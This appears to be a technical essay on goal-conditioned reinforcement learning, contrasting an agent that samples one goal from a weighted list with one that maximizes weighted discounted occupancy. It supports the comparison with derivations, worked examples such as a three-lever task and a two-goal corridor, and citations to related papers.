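# Reaching a sampled goal versus maximizing a weighted goal distribution

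## Goal-conditioned agents, occupancy and value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the results of its own actions. Usually a designer specifies a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a family of tasks. The agent receives a goal, such as "be in the kitchen", along with its view of the world, and learns to reach any goal in some large set. One trained agent can then perform many tasks, as long as each consists of reaching a single place or condition.

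When a user gives an agent several weighted goals, such as 70% hall and 30% kitchen, the instruction has two reasonable readings. The agent could draw one goal at those odds and pursue it, or it could maximize the total time it spends in the goals, with time in each goal multiplied by its weight. These readings can call for different behaviour.

### The decision process and the goal

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A reward function $r(s)$ assigns a number to each state, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least zero and less than one, reduces the weight of later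 rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ takes the goal $g$ as a second input. The usual reward is one when the state is the goal and zero otherwise. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GCHR* that with this reward, nobody has to design a measure of distance to the goal. They also let a goal be a feature of the state, so that every state with the robot in the kitchen satisfies "be in the kitchen", regardless of its arm's position. In continuous spaces, a trajectory almost never hits an exact point, so the zero-or-one reward breaks down and one has to work with probability densities. The finite case is enough to explain the ideas.

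### Occupancy

How well does a policy do at a goal? The natural measure is the share of discounted time it spends there:

$$d(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = g)$$

This is the discounted occupancy of $g$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies of all the states add up to one, so a policy that raises the occupancy of one state must lower it elsewhere. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) interprets occupancy as a probability. If the length of a run is drawn from a geometric distribution, with a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step, the occupancy of $g$ is the probability that the agent is in $g$ when the run ends.

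Suppose the agent reaches the goal for certain at step $k$ and never leaves. Every term before $k$ is zero and every term from $k$ on is $\gamma^t$, so

$$d(g) = (1-\gamma)\left(\gamma^k + \gamma^{k+1} + \dots\right) = \gamma^k.$$

A goal five steps away is worth 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and a goal twenty steps away 0.12. If the arrival time $H$ is random, the occupancy is the average of $\gamma^H$, a step that ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* works through. This differs from $\gamma$ raised to the average arrival time. Discounting therefore favors an agent that arrives at step 1 or step 19 with equal odds, which gets 0.52, over one that always arrives at step 10, which gets 0.35.

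(A warning for anyone comparing formulas across papers: some authors start the sum at step one, which shifts exponents by one or changes the total slightly.)

### Value, and why it is linear for a fixed policy

The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the same sum when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. An agent can choose an action by comparing $Q$ across the available actions and taking the one with the largest value. For the zero-or-one goal reward, $(1-\gamma)V^\pi(s)$ equals the occupancy of the goal from $s$. Eysenbach and colleagues build the factor $1-\gamma$ into the reward, so their $Q$ for a goal is a probability.

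Now take an arbitrary reward function and hold the policy fixed. Regrouping the sum by state instead of by time gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,V^\pi = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_s P(s_t = s)\, r(s) = \sum_s d(s)\, r(s).$$

The occupancies depend on the policy and the environment. The reward only multiplies them, so doubling the reward doubles the value, and adding two reward functions adds their values. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) gives the corresponding result for action values. Its successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,\cdot)$ is the expected discounted time spent in each place after starting from $s$ with action $a$, without the factor $1-\gamma$. The action values are the matrix-vector product $Q^\pi_r = M^\pi r$, so anyone who has $M^\pi$ can evaluate the policy on any reward without running it again.

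A reward function with non-negative entries is a weighted list of goals. Dividing the entries by their total gives weights $w_g$ that sum to one, and the policy's score on the list is $\sum_g w_g\, d(g)$. The division rescales every policy's value by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Negative entries can be removed by adding a large enough constant to the reward everywhere. In an endless process, this raises every policy's value by the same amount and so also preserves the ranking, but the resulting list tends to include nearly every state.

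Suppose a robot starts at its dock. The hall is one step away, the kitchen is one step beyond the hall, and $\gamma = 0.9$. One policy goes through the hall to the kitchen and stays there, while another stops in the hall.

| Policy | Dock | Hall | Kitchen | Score, 70% hall and 30% kitchen | Score, 20% hall and 80% kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the kitchen | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.306 | 0.666 |
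| Stop in the hall | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.630 | 0.180 |

Each score is a weighted sum of the three occupancies in its row. The occupancies don't change with the weights, so each score is linear in the weights. But the better policy does change with the weights, so the maximum score over policies is not linear in them.

The distinction matters because a goal-conditioned agent typically learns single-goal values rather than a row of this table. Each value is the occupancy of a goal under the policy that is best for that goal alone, which is 0.90 for the hall and 0.81 for the kitchen. No single policy achieves both. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) makes the same distinction. The entries of a successor measure can be added because each is the value of a unit reward at one state under a common policy. In a table of goal-dependent values,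 the policy changes from entry to entry, and the table does not contain the information needed to optimize a mixture of goals.

The ICLR Blogposts article goes the other way and turns a whole reward function into a single goal. It adds two states to the environment, success and failure, which the agent can never leave. At each step the process continues with probability $\gamma$. Otherwise it ends, in success with probability equal to the reward (scaled to lie between zero and one) and in failure if not. The probability of ending in success is then exactly the normalized discounted value, so the best policy for reaching success is also the best policy for the original reward. The conversion is mathematically neat but less impressive as a shortcut. In a 48-state cliff-walking grid, ordinary Q-learning on the original problem soon succeeded every time, while goal-reaching methods on the converted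 problem struggled to match it. More importantly here, the conversion writes the reward into the transition probabilities. An agent that has already learned to reach kitchens and halls has never encountered the new success state, so its training doesn't give it a ready-made way to get there.

### Staying, leaving and first visits

Occupancy counts every moment in the goal, so a policy's score depends on what it does after arriving. For a policy that doesn't change over time, the occupancy of $g$ from a start $s$ splits into two factors:

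$$d_s(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^H\right] \times d_g(g)$$

The first factor is the discount at first arrival. The second is the occupancy of $g$ for an agent that starts in $g$, which measures how well it stays there or comes back. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) derive this factorization in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, with sums that start at step one.

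If the goal is absorbing, so that the agent stays there whatever it does, the second factor is one and only the arrival time matters. If the agent can leave, the second factor can be as low as $1-\gamma$, which happens when the agent spends one step there and never returns. If the goal gives reward only on the first visit, like food that is gone once eaten, the second factor does not appear.

Counting every visit to a goal can rank policies differently from counting only the first. *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani, 2021) compares a slow policy that keeps re-entering the goal with a quick one that reaches it once. Suppose the slow policy arrives at step 4 and returns every second step, while the quick one arrives at step 2 and never returns. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the slow policy has the higher occupancy, 0.35 against 0.08. If only first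 visits count, the quick policy scores higher, 0.81 against 0.66.

With a single goal and no deadline, the choice between rewarding occupancy and rewarding the first visit makes little difference. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that among policies that don't change over time, the best one for occupancy is also the best one for the first visit, because a policy that reaches the goal fast from everywhere also returns to it fast. With a deadline, the best policies can differ. In their counterexample, a traveller can cross a river by a bridge, which takes three steps in all, or jump from either of two spots along the way, with a failed jump ending the attempt. The jump works 8% of the time from the first spot and 8.5% from the second, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A traveller who earns reward for lasting presence on the far side should take the bridge. One who must be across at exactly step two should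 walk on and jump from the second spot. One who must arrive within two steps, the sooner the better, should jump at once.

Having several goals also breaks the agreement between occupancy and first visits, even without a deadline. Take two neighbouring goals with weight one half each, the nearer one step away. No policy can score above 0.5 on occupancy, because the shares of time spent at the two goals cannot add up to more than one. If only first visits count, the agent can visit both and score $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.855$. The first-visit reward also depends on where the agent has already been, not only on its current state. Moskovitz and colleagues note that restoring the Markov property would require an extra bit of memory for every state. Their replacement for occupancy, the expected discount at first arrival, still preserves linearity for a fixed policy.

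Papers that make goals absorbing, such as that of Lei and colleagues, do so only for the goal the agent is currently pursuing. A robot heading for the kitchen can still walk through the hall, even though it would stay in the hall if the hall were its goal. If both rooms are on one list of goals and both are absorbing, a robot that enters the hall can no longer reach the kitchen. Single-goal values learned under the first convention are therefore values for a slightly different environment from the one used with the list.

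### Goals for training and goals as a task

Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent optimized for one reward function transfers poorly to new objectives, whereas one that first learns about its environment can adapt once it is given a reward. Goals are useful for this early learning because they are easy to obtain, since any state the agent has visited can serve as one. Hindsight relabelling turns a run that missed its intended goal into a successful example of reaching the state where it ended. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots this way with no demonstrations and no rewards. Using much deeper networks than usual, with up to 1,024 layers, improved their goal-reaching algorithm's performance twofold to fiftyfold.

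Goal-conditioned training draws practice goals from a goal distribution, which is a list of goals with non-negative weights that sum to one. The weights determine how often the agent practises each goal. The objective is the agent's average occupancy of the goal it was told to reach, over goals drawn from this distribution. Because the policy sees the goal, it can be optimized for each goal separately. In the ideal case, the weights therefore don't affect the solution, as long as every goal has positive weight.

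With finite data and finite networks, the choice of training goals matters a good deal. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that training on more distant goals makes policies less sensitive to which goal they receive and worse at reaching nearby goals, even when a perfect planner supplies those nearby goals. Designers therefore choose training goals for what they teach the agent, not to specify what it should care about. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes goals from four sources: the current state, two kinds of later state from the same recorded run, and random states from the whole dataset. It then tests the agent on five fixed pairs of start and goal. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) changes the goal distribution during training, using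 a second agent that searches for hard goals and a filter that favors those of intermediate difficulty.

A weighted list of goals that a user gives the agent as a task after training has the same mathematical form as the training goal distribution, but its weights express what the user wants, and the agent has to act on the list as a whole. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy can't take such a list as input because it accepts only one goal. Touati and Ollivier describe the inability to adapt immediately to weighted combinations of target states as one of the limits of goal-trained agents. This limit is part of their case for forward-backward representations, a pair of learned functions that turns any reward function into a policy.

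## Two readings of a goal distribution

An agent can draw one goal from the distribution and pursue it (the committed reading), or maximize its weighted time in all the goals (the mixture reading). Their formulas look almost alike, so it is easy to mistake a result about one reading for a result about the other.

### The formulas

Let $w_g$ be the weight of goal $g$, and let $d^\pi(g)$ be the discounted occupancy of $g$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from its starting state. The mixture reading is the problem

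$$\max_\pi \sum_g w_g\, d^\pi(g),$$

where $\pi$ takes only the state as input. The committed reading has two stages. The agent first needs a best policy for each goal alone,

$$\pi_g \in \arg\max_\pi d^\pi(g).$$

It then draws a goal $h$ with probability $w_h$ and follows $\pi_h$ from start to finish.

The mixture reading is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $w_g$ for each step spent in goal $g$ and zero elsewhere. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) uses the same reduction for other kinds of objectives, replacing a weighted sum of expected values with the expected value of one weighted reward, which a single-objective solver can handle.

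The same problem arises if someone draws a goal and doesn't tell the agent which one. Under any policy $\pi$, the agent's expected share of time in that goal is $\sum_g w_g\, d^\pi(g)$. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), adapting a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir, proves more generally that an agent unsure of its reward function maximizes its expected return by optimizing the average of the candidates.

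This shortcut works because only the reward is uncertain. When the transition probabilities are uncertain too, averaging them can mislead the agent. As Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, points out, the best policy for the averaged environment generally differs from the best policy given the agent's beliefs. In a standard exploration task, an agent that planned for the averaged environment often got stuck in poor behaviour. The hall and the kitchen are in the same building whichever one counts, so averaging their rewards is exact. (Averaging their single-goal values is a different operation, and it does go wrong.)

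*Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general definition that covers the committed reading, in which an agent samples a policy from a distribution over policies and follows it for an entire episode. The paper calls such a distribution a "policy mixture", which is unfortunate here because following one belongs to the committed reading. Blier and colleagues suggest something similar for exploration, where the agent picks a goal and keeps it for some time. Keeping the goal matters because an agent that redraws it at every step behaves quite differently.

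### Three scores and their order

There are two sensible ways to score a committed agent. One gives it full credit for time in the goal it drew and none for time anywhere else. The other ignores the draw and credits time in every listed goal according to that goal's weight. The best score on the mixture is a third number.

The informed value is the weighted average of the best occupancies:

$$I = \sum_g w_g \max_\pi d^\pi(g).$$

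An agent achieves it when it knows which goal was drawn and only that goal counts. It doesn't matter who makes the draw.

The mixture optimum is the best weighted occupancy of any single policy:

$$M = \max_\pi \sum_g w_g\, d^\pi(g).$$

The committed score is what an agent earns on the whole list when it draws its own goal and pursues it:

$$C = \sum_h w_h \sum_g w_g\, d^{\pi_h}(g).$$

For the 70/30 list, the robot's best occupancy is 0.90 for the hall and 0.81 for the kitchen, so the informed value is $0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.873$. The mixture optimum is 0.630, which the robot achieves by stopping in the hall. A committed robot scores 0.630 on the list when it draws the hall and 0.306 when it draws the kitchen, for an average of 0.533. The same behaviour therefore scores 0.873 if only the drawn goal counts, or 0.533 if the whole weighted list counts.

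The order $I \ge M \ge C$ holds in every environment. If a policy doesn't depend on the drawn goal, its occupancy of each goal is at most the best possible occupancy of that goal. Multiplying these occupancies by the weights and adding them up shows that the policy's score on the list is at most $I$. This bound also holds for the best such policy, so $I \ge M$.

A shorter argument comes from stochastic programming, the study of optimization with uncertain data. If the agent can choose a separate policy for each goal, the optimum is $I$. Requiring all of these policies to be the same gives $M$. An extra constraint can't improve an optimum, so $M$ can't be better than $I$. *Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) uses this argument to compare decisions made after the uncertainty has resolved with decisions that must be the same in every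 scenario.

Each $\pi_h$ is a single policy, so its score on the list is at most $M$. The committed score is a weighted average of these scores, so it is also at most $M$, which proves the second inequality. The committed agent flips a coin and remembers the result, which a policy that maps states to actions doesn't do, but this can't raise its score above $M$.

The same order appears in Dimitrakakis's setting, where the agent is unsure which environment it is in. The expected value of the best policy for each environment is an upper bound on what any one policy can achieve, and the score of any fixed policy is a lower bound on the optimum. One agent in his experiments sampled a single environment from its beliefs and followed the best policy for that sample. It loosely resembles the committed agent, but it kept learning and resampling. It explored too much, and its total reward improved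 as it planned for more samples at once.

The informed value equals the mixture optimum exactly when one policy is best for every goal with positive weight. This is trivially true when the list has only one goal, and it is also true when a moving walkway carries the agent past both goals whatever it does. The mixture optimum equals the committed score exactly when every policy the agent might draw is optimal for the list. For example, suppose two absorbing goals of equal weight are each one certain step away, in opposite directions, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Going to either one scores 0.45, so the committed score equals the mixture optimum, even though the informed value is 0.90.

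With $n$ goals, the informed value $I$ is at most $n$ times the mixture optimum. The best policy for $g$ alone scores at least $w_g \max_\pi d^\pi(g)$ on the list, which is one of the $n$ terms that sum to $I$. The mixture optimum is therefore at least as large as the largest term, which is at least $I/n$, so knowing which of two goals counts can at most double the score.

### Three levers

The best policy for the list may not be the best policy for any single goal, though in the examples so far it was best for one of them. For example, an agent can pull only one of three levers and lands somewhere at the next step. Goals A and B have equal weight and are absorbing, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

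- Lever a leads to A with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a dead end.
- Lever b leads to B with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a dead end.
- Lever c leads to A or B, with probability 0.5 each.

An absorbing goal that the agent reaches at step one with probability $p$ has occupancy $0.9p$.

| Lever | Occupancy of A | Occupancy of B | Score on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.72 | 0 | 0.36 |
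| b | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An agent that knows which goal counts pulls that goal's lever, so the informed value is 0.72. The mixture optimum is 0.45, which comes from pulling lever c. Choosing a lever at random can't beat 0.45, because its expected score is an average of the values in the last column. A committed agent pulls lever a or lever b and scores 0.36 either way.

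Lever c is the best choice for the list because it never leads to the dead end. With lever c, the agent spends 90% of its discounted time in one goal or the other, compared with 72% with lever a or b. A committed agent never pulls lever c, because it only follows policies that are best for a single goal, and lever c isn't the best choice for either goal.

The result depends on the probability $p$ that each of levers a and b works. For $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the informed value is $0.9p$, the mixture optimum is 0.45, and the committed score is $0.45p$. At $p = 1$ the committed agent loses nothing, since all three levers score 0.45 on the list. Below $p = 0.5$, lever c is the best choice for A and for B, so the informed value, mixture optimum, and committed score are all 0.45.

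At exactly $p = 0.5$, lever c is as good as lever a for A and as good as lever b for B. A committed agent that chooses lever c for both goals scores 0.45, while one that chooses lever a for A and lever b for B scores 0.225. Unlike the other two scores, the committed score can therefore depend on how the agent breaks ties.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a less artificial example of an action like lever c. A robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. After enough training, it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so peeking is the worse strategy in all of them. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, however, peeking is the better strategy in new zoos. The robot is uncertain about how to read the map, not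 about its goal, but the example is similar in that an action can be best on average without being best in any of the cases the agent has solved.

### What the weights do in training

The usual training objective for a goal-conditioned agent also contains a weighted sum over goals:

$$\max_\pi \sum_g w_g\, d^{\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot,\, g)}(g).$$

Goal-conditioned training differs from the mixture reading only in that the policy sees $g$. The ideal policy therefore solves each goal separately, whatever the weights, as long as they are positive. In the lever example, the ideal goal-conditioned agent pulls lever a for A and lever b for B, whether the weights are 50/50 or 99/1. The maximum of the training objective is the informed value. When such an agent receives a weighted list of goals under the committed reading, the weights affect only which goal it draws.

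*Learning to Execute* (2021) includes a distribution of goals in the problem and defines the optimal goal-conditioned policy as one that acts optimally for any of them. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) measures the average probability of success over a test distribution of goals. It assumes a uniform distribution for simplicity but notes that any distribution would work. Changing the distribution would still change the average, because some goals are harder than others.

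A good training score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well under the mixture reading. An agent that has learned the lever task perfectly scores 0.72 in training. If it then receives the 50/50 list, draws one goal and pursues it, it scores 0.36, while an untrained agent that happens to pull lever c scores 0.45.

Real networks may use their goal input less well than the ideal agent does. In the extreme case, a network ignores the input and follows one policy for all goals, so its training score can't exceed the mixture optimum. The weights then matter as much as they do in the mixture reading, and the network's best policy in the lever task is to pull lever c every time.

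Trained networks fall in between, and *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* offers an explanation for why they become less sensitive to the goal. A distant goal often reveals little about the next action. If a robot has to put three objects in place, up to six orders can lead to the same final arrangement, so a picture of that arrangement doesn't show which object to move first. A network trained on many such goals learns to rely on the current state instead. Mixing unrelated states in among the training goals lowered performance for every algorithm tested. Training networks to match the input sensitivity of a teacher that had seen only nearby goals improved performance, especially in tasks with several objects. The claim that the weights affect only which goal is drawn is therefore only approximately true of a trained agent, though it holds exactly for an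 ideal one.

Modirshanechi and colleagues measure how much an agent's behaviour depends on its goal by "goal sensitivity", the average gain from pursuing the goal that counts instead of one drawn independently at random. For an ideal agent, this is the informed value minus the committed score, or 0.36 in the lever example. Of that, 0.27 is the gap between the informed value and the mixture optimum, and 0.09 is what the agent loses by committing instead of pulling lever c.

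They also prove that when the list contains all $N$ states with equal weight, the agent's average performance is its goal sensitivity plus $1/N$. This is because a policy's occupancies add up to one, so every policy scores $1/N$ on such a list. The robot with a dock, a hall and a kitchen, for example, scores one third wherever it goes. The list therefore gives the agent nothing to optimize under the mixture reading, but it is still a valid instruction to go to a random place under the committed reading.

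### The value of knowing the goal

Decision theorists call the gap between the informed value and the mixture optimum the expected value of perfect information. *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) computes it as the value of deciding after the uncertainty has resolved minus the value of the best decision made beforehand, and describes it as the most anyone should spend on gathering information.

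In the lever example, the gap is $0.72 - 0.45 = 0.27$. Suppose someone has drawn A or B in secret, and the agent can ask which but has to wait at the levers for the answer. Each step of waiting multiplies its eventual occupancy by 0.9, so asking is worthwhile if the answer takes at most four steps. A four-step wait gives an expected occupancy of $0.9^4 \times 0.72 \approx 0.47$, slightly more than the 0.45 from pulling lever c at once, while a five-step wait gives only 0.43.

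One can also see the gap as unavoidable regret. An agent that doesn't know which goal counts will usually do worse than an agent that does, and the best it can do is to keep the average shortfall small:

$$\min_\pi \sum_g w_g \left[\max_{\pi'} d^{\pi'}(g) - d^\pi(g)\right] = I - M.$$

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses this quantity to choose where an agent watches an expert to infer a reward function. One of the paper's mazes has three possible goal squares, and the expert always walks to the nearest, so watching the same maze repeatedly reveals nothing about the other two. The method next picks the maze with the largest minimum regret under the agent's current beliefs, which is where the agent would lose the most reward by not knowing the reward function. With a few mazes chosen this way, the agent recovered the locations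 of all three goals.

They prefer regret to a plain measure of uncertainty because some uncertainty has no practical consequences. It is wasteful to learn the reward of a state that no optimal policy would visit. The same is true in the lever example when levers a and b work less than half the time. The agent may have no idea whether A or B counts, but lever c is its best choice in both cases, so finding out would not change what it should do.

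The mixture optimum assumes that the agent learns nothing about the secret draw while acting. In the dock example, with equal weights on the hall and the kitchen, a robot that can't tell whether it is in the right room can score at most 0.45. If it sees the reward as soon as it enters the right room, it can walk to the hall, stay if the reward arrives, and go on to the kitchen if not. Its occupancy of the right room is then 0.90 if the hall counts and 0.81 if the kitchen counts, or 0.855 on average. This equals the full informed value because the route to the kitchen passes through the hall anyway. In the lever example, the same feedback would be useless because the agent can no longer leave when it sees it.

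Standard algorithms can miss this opportunity. Ghosh and colleagues trained agents to name the item of clothing in a picture, guessing until they were right. On new pictures, an ordinary deep Q-learning agent that guessed wrong kept repeating the same answer. Two variants performed equally well in training but did better on new pictures: one guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked down its list of likely answers. If a user can't say which goal counts but can recognize it once the agent reaches it, letting the agent see the user's reaction may help far more than choosing the weights carefully.

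### A user for each reading

The mixture reading works best when the user will accept any of the goals. With equal weights, the score on the list is proportional to the total time in all of them, which is what such a user cares about. Lever c always gets the agent to an acceptable place, while levers a and b fail one time in five. Touati and Ollivier tested this kind of task in simulated mazes, and their forward-backward agent succeeded in reaching the nearer of two equally rewarded positions. A committed agent would set out for the farther one in half of its runs. If the near position is two steps away and the far one ten, on separate paths, an agent that always goes to the near one spends 81% of its discounted time in an acceptable place, while the committed agent averages 58%.

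The same reading does not suit a user who wants variety. The goal states in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* might be stable molecular structures, and a policy that maximizes return may find one of them and keep producing it. Whether a list of weights should count as a request for variety is a separate question.

The mixture reading is still the right one when a user wants one particular goal but hasn't revealed which. In the lever example, an agent that guesses the goal and pursues only that guess achieves the user's actual goal 40% of the time, because it has to guess right and the lever has to work. Pulling lever c achieves the user's goal 50% of the time. Asking the user which goal they want is better than guessing.

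The committed reading applies only if the draw itself has consequences for the user. Suppose a dispatcher draws one of two customers, who live at doors A and B, and loads that customer's parcel onto the robot. Arriving at the other door is now worthless. The robot delivers the parcel 80% of the time if it pulls the lever for the right door, but only 50% of the time if it pulls lever c. An engineer who tests the robot on randomly chosen goals is in a similar position, because a run that ends at B doesn't count as a success when the goal was A.

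In both cases the user wants the agent to pursue a single goal, and the relevant score is the informed value. If the draw happens only inside the agent, and time spent in each goal counts in proportion to that goal's weight, drawing a goal cannot raise the expected score and often lowers it.

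## Drawing one goal and following it

How well a committed agent does depends heavily on its keeping the goal it drew.

### A corridor with two goals

Take a corridor with five positions, numbered from −2 to 2. The agent starts at 0 and moves one position left or right at each step. Each end is an absorbing goal with weight one half, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

A committed agent draws an end, walks there in two steps and stays. Its occupancy of that end is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so it scores half of that, 0.405, on the list. No policy can do better, because reaching an end takes at least two steps and time at either end is worth one half. Committing therefore attains the mixture optimum here, unlike in the three-levers example.

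Now suppose the agent redraws its goal at every step. The policy for one end moves left and the policy for the other moves right, so the agent wanders at random until it hits an end. Let $v$ be its expected discount at arrival when it starts from 0, and $u$ the same quantity from position 1 or −1. Then

$$v = 0.9\,u, \qquad u = 0.9\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot v\right),$$

which gives $v = 0.405 + 0.405\,v$, or $v \approx 0.68$. The score on the list falls from 0.405 to 0.34. (An agent that averages the two goals' values instead of drawing a goal does worse still, and never leaves the middle.)

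The loss from redrawing the goal grows quickly with the distance to the ends. If the ends are ten steps away, the committed agent's occupancy of its goal is 0.35, while the redrawing agent's occupancy of both ends combined is 0.019. The redrawing agent moves in a random walk and takes 100 steps on average to reach an end, while the committed agent takes ten.

### How long to keep the draw

The same corridor appears in research on exploration. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a hypothesis in proportion to its current beliefs and acts as if the hypothesis were true. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) considers a chain with a prize at one end. The agent doesn't know which end, and each episode lasts only long enough to walk to one of them. An agent that draws once per episode learns where the prize is in one episode. If each end is $N$ steps away, an agent that redraws at every step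 moves at random and needs about $2^N$ episodes to find the prize, which is about a thousand for $N = 10$.

An exploring agent has a reason to redraw eventually, because it learns as it goes. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) describes a compromise that Strens proposed in 2000, in which the agent keeps a sampled policy for an interval and then samples again using the latest data. With suitable intervals, this uses data more efficiently than resampling at every step. A committed agent's weights don't change while it walks, so redrawing gives it no such benefit. In the short corridor, redrawing every two steps would be harmless, because the agent would arrive before the first redraw.

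Redrawing sometimes works better than committing, however. Suppose an agent has to press two buttons in a row, choosing A or B each time. Pressing the same button twice leads to the goal of that name 60% of the time and otherwise to a dead end. Pressing one of each is the equivalent of lever c and leads to goal A or goal B with equal probability. An agent committed to one goal should press that goal's button twice, so it reaches a goal in 60% of its runs. An agent that redraws between presses mixes the buttons by chance half the time, so it reaches a goal in 80%.

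### One policy with the same occupancy

In the corridor, a committed agent doesn't need memory, because it can tell from its position which way it was going. Only an agent heading right ever reaches position 1, for example. A policy that flips a coin at 0 and always moves outward elsewhere therefore behaves exactly like the committed agent.

This is a special case of a classical result. Take any set of policies $\pi_g$, draw one at the start of each run with probability $w_g$, and follow it to the end. The average occupancy of a state is then

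$$d(s) = \sum_g w_g\, d^{\pi_g}(s).$$

Define the posterior probability of each goal, given the state, as that goal's share of this occupancy:

$$p(g \mid s) = \frac{w_g\, d^{\pi_g}(s)}{d(s)}.$$

If every run has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step, this is the probability that an agent whose run ends in $s$ was pursuing $g$. Now mix the actions using these probabilities:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_g p(g \mid s)\, \pi_g(a \mid s).$$

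This single policy sees only the state, and it has the same occupancy $d$ as the mixture. To prove it, start from the fact that an agent in $s'$ either began there or arrived from somewhere else. For each $\pi_g$ and a starting state $s_0$,

$$d^{\pi_g}(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[s' = s_0] + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_g}(s)\,\pi_g(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Multiply by $w_g$ and add over the goals. By the definition of the posterior, $\sum_g w_g\, d^{\pi_g}(s)\,\pi_g(a \mid s)$ equals $d(s)\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$, so

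$$d(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[s' = s_0] + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The occupancy of $\bar\pi$ must satisfy this equation. The equation has only one solution when $\gamma < 1$, because each time it is substituted into itself, any difference between two solutions shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$. So $d$ is the occupancy of $\bar\pi$.

An agent that redraws its goal at every step uses the same formula with $w_g$ in place of $p(g \mid s)$. The two weights are equal at the start of the corridor, where the agent's position carries no information about its goal. At position 1, the posterior for the right-hand end is one, but the redrawing agent still gives that end a weight of one half and turns back half the time.

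The posterior is less extreme when moves can go the wrong way. If this happens on 20% of moves, an agent heading right sometimes lands on −1, and spends a quarter as much discounted time there as on 1. At position 1 the posterior for the right-hand end is therefore 0.8, so the posterior-weighted policy tries to turn back with probability 0.2. The table gives the total occupancy of the two ends, which is twice the score on the list.

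| Agent | No slips | 20% slips |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one end and keeps it | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mixes actions by the posterior | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Redraws at every step | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Flips a coin at 0, then heads for the nearer end | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The first two rows agree, as they must. But when slips are possible, the committed agent no longer reaches the mixture optimum. If it slips to −1 on its way to the right-hand end, it walks back past the start even though it is next to an equally weighted goal.

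Researchers have rediscovered the result several times under different names. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, give the version with posterior weights. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy, including in infinite state spaces. They knew the finite case only from unpublished lecture notes, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces the construction to work from the 1990s.

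### Same occupancy, different runs

Two policies with equal occupancy can behave differently. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a policy that presses "continue" a fixed number of times and then stops, so all its runs have the same length. The memoryless policy with the same occupancy doesn't track how many times it has continued. It stops with a fixed probability at each step, so its runs vary in length. That probability depends on the discount factor, so a policy that matches at $\gamma = 0.9$ generally doesn't match at $\gamma = 0.99$.

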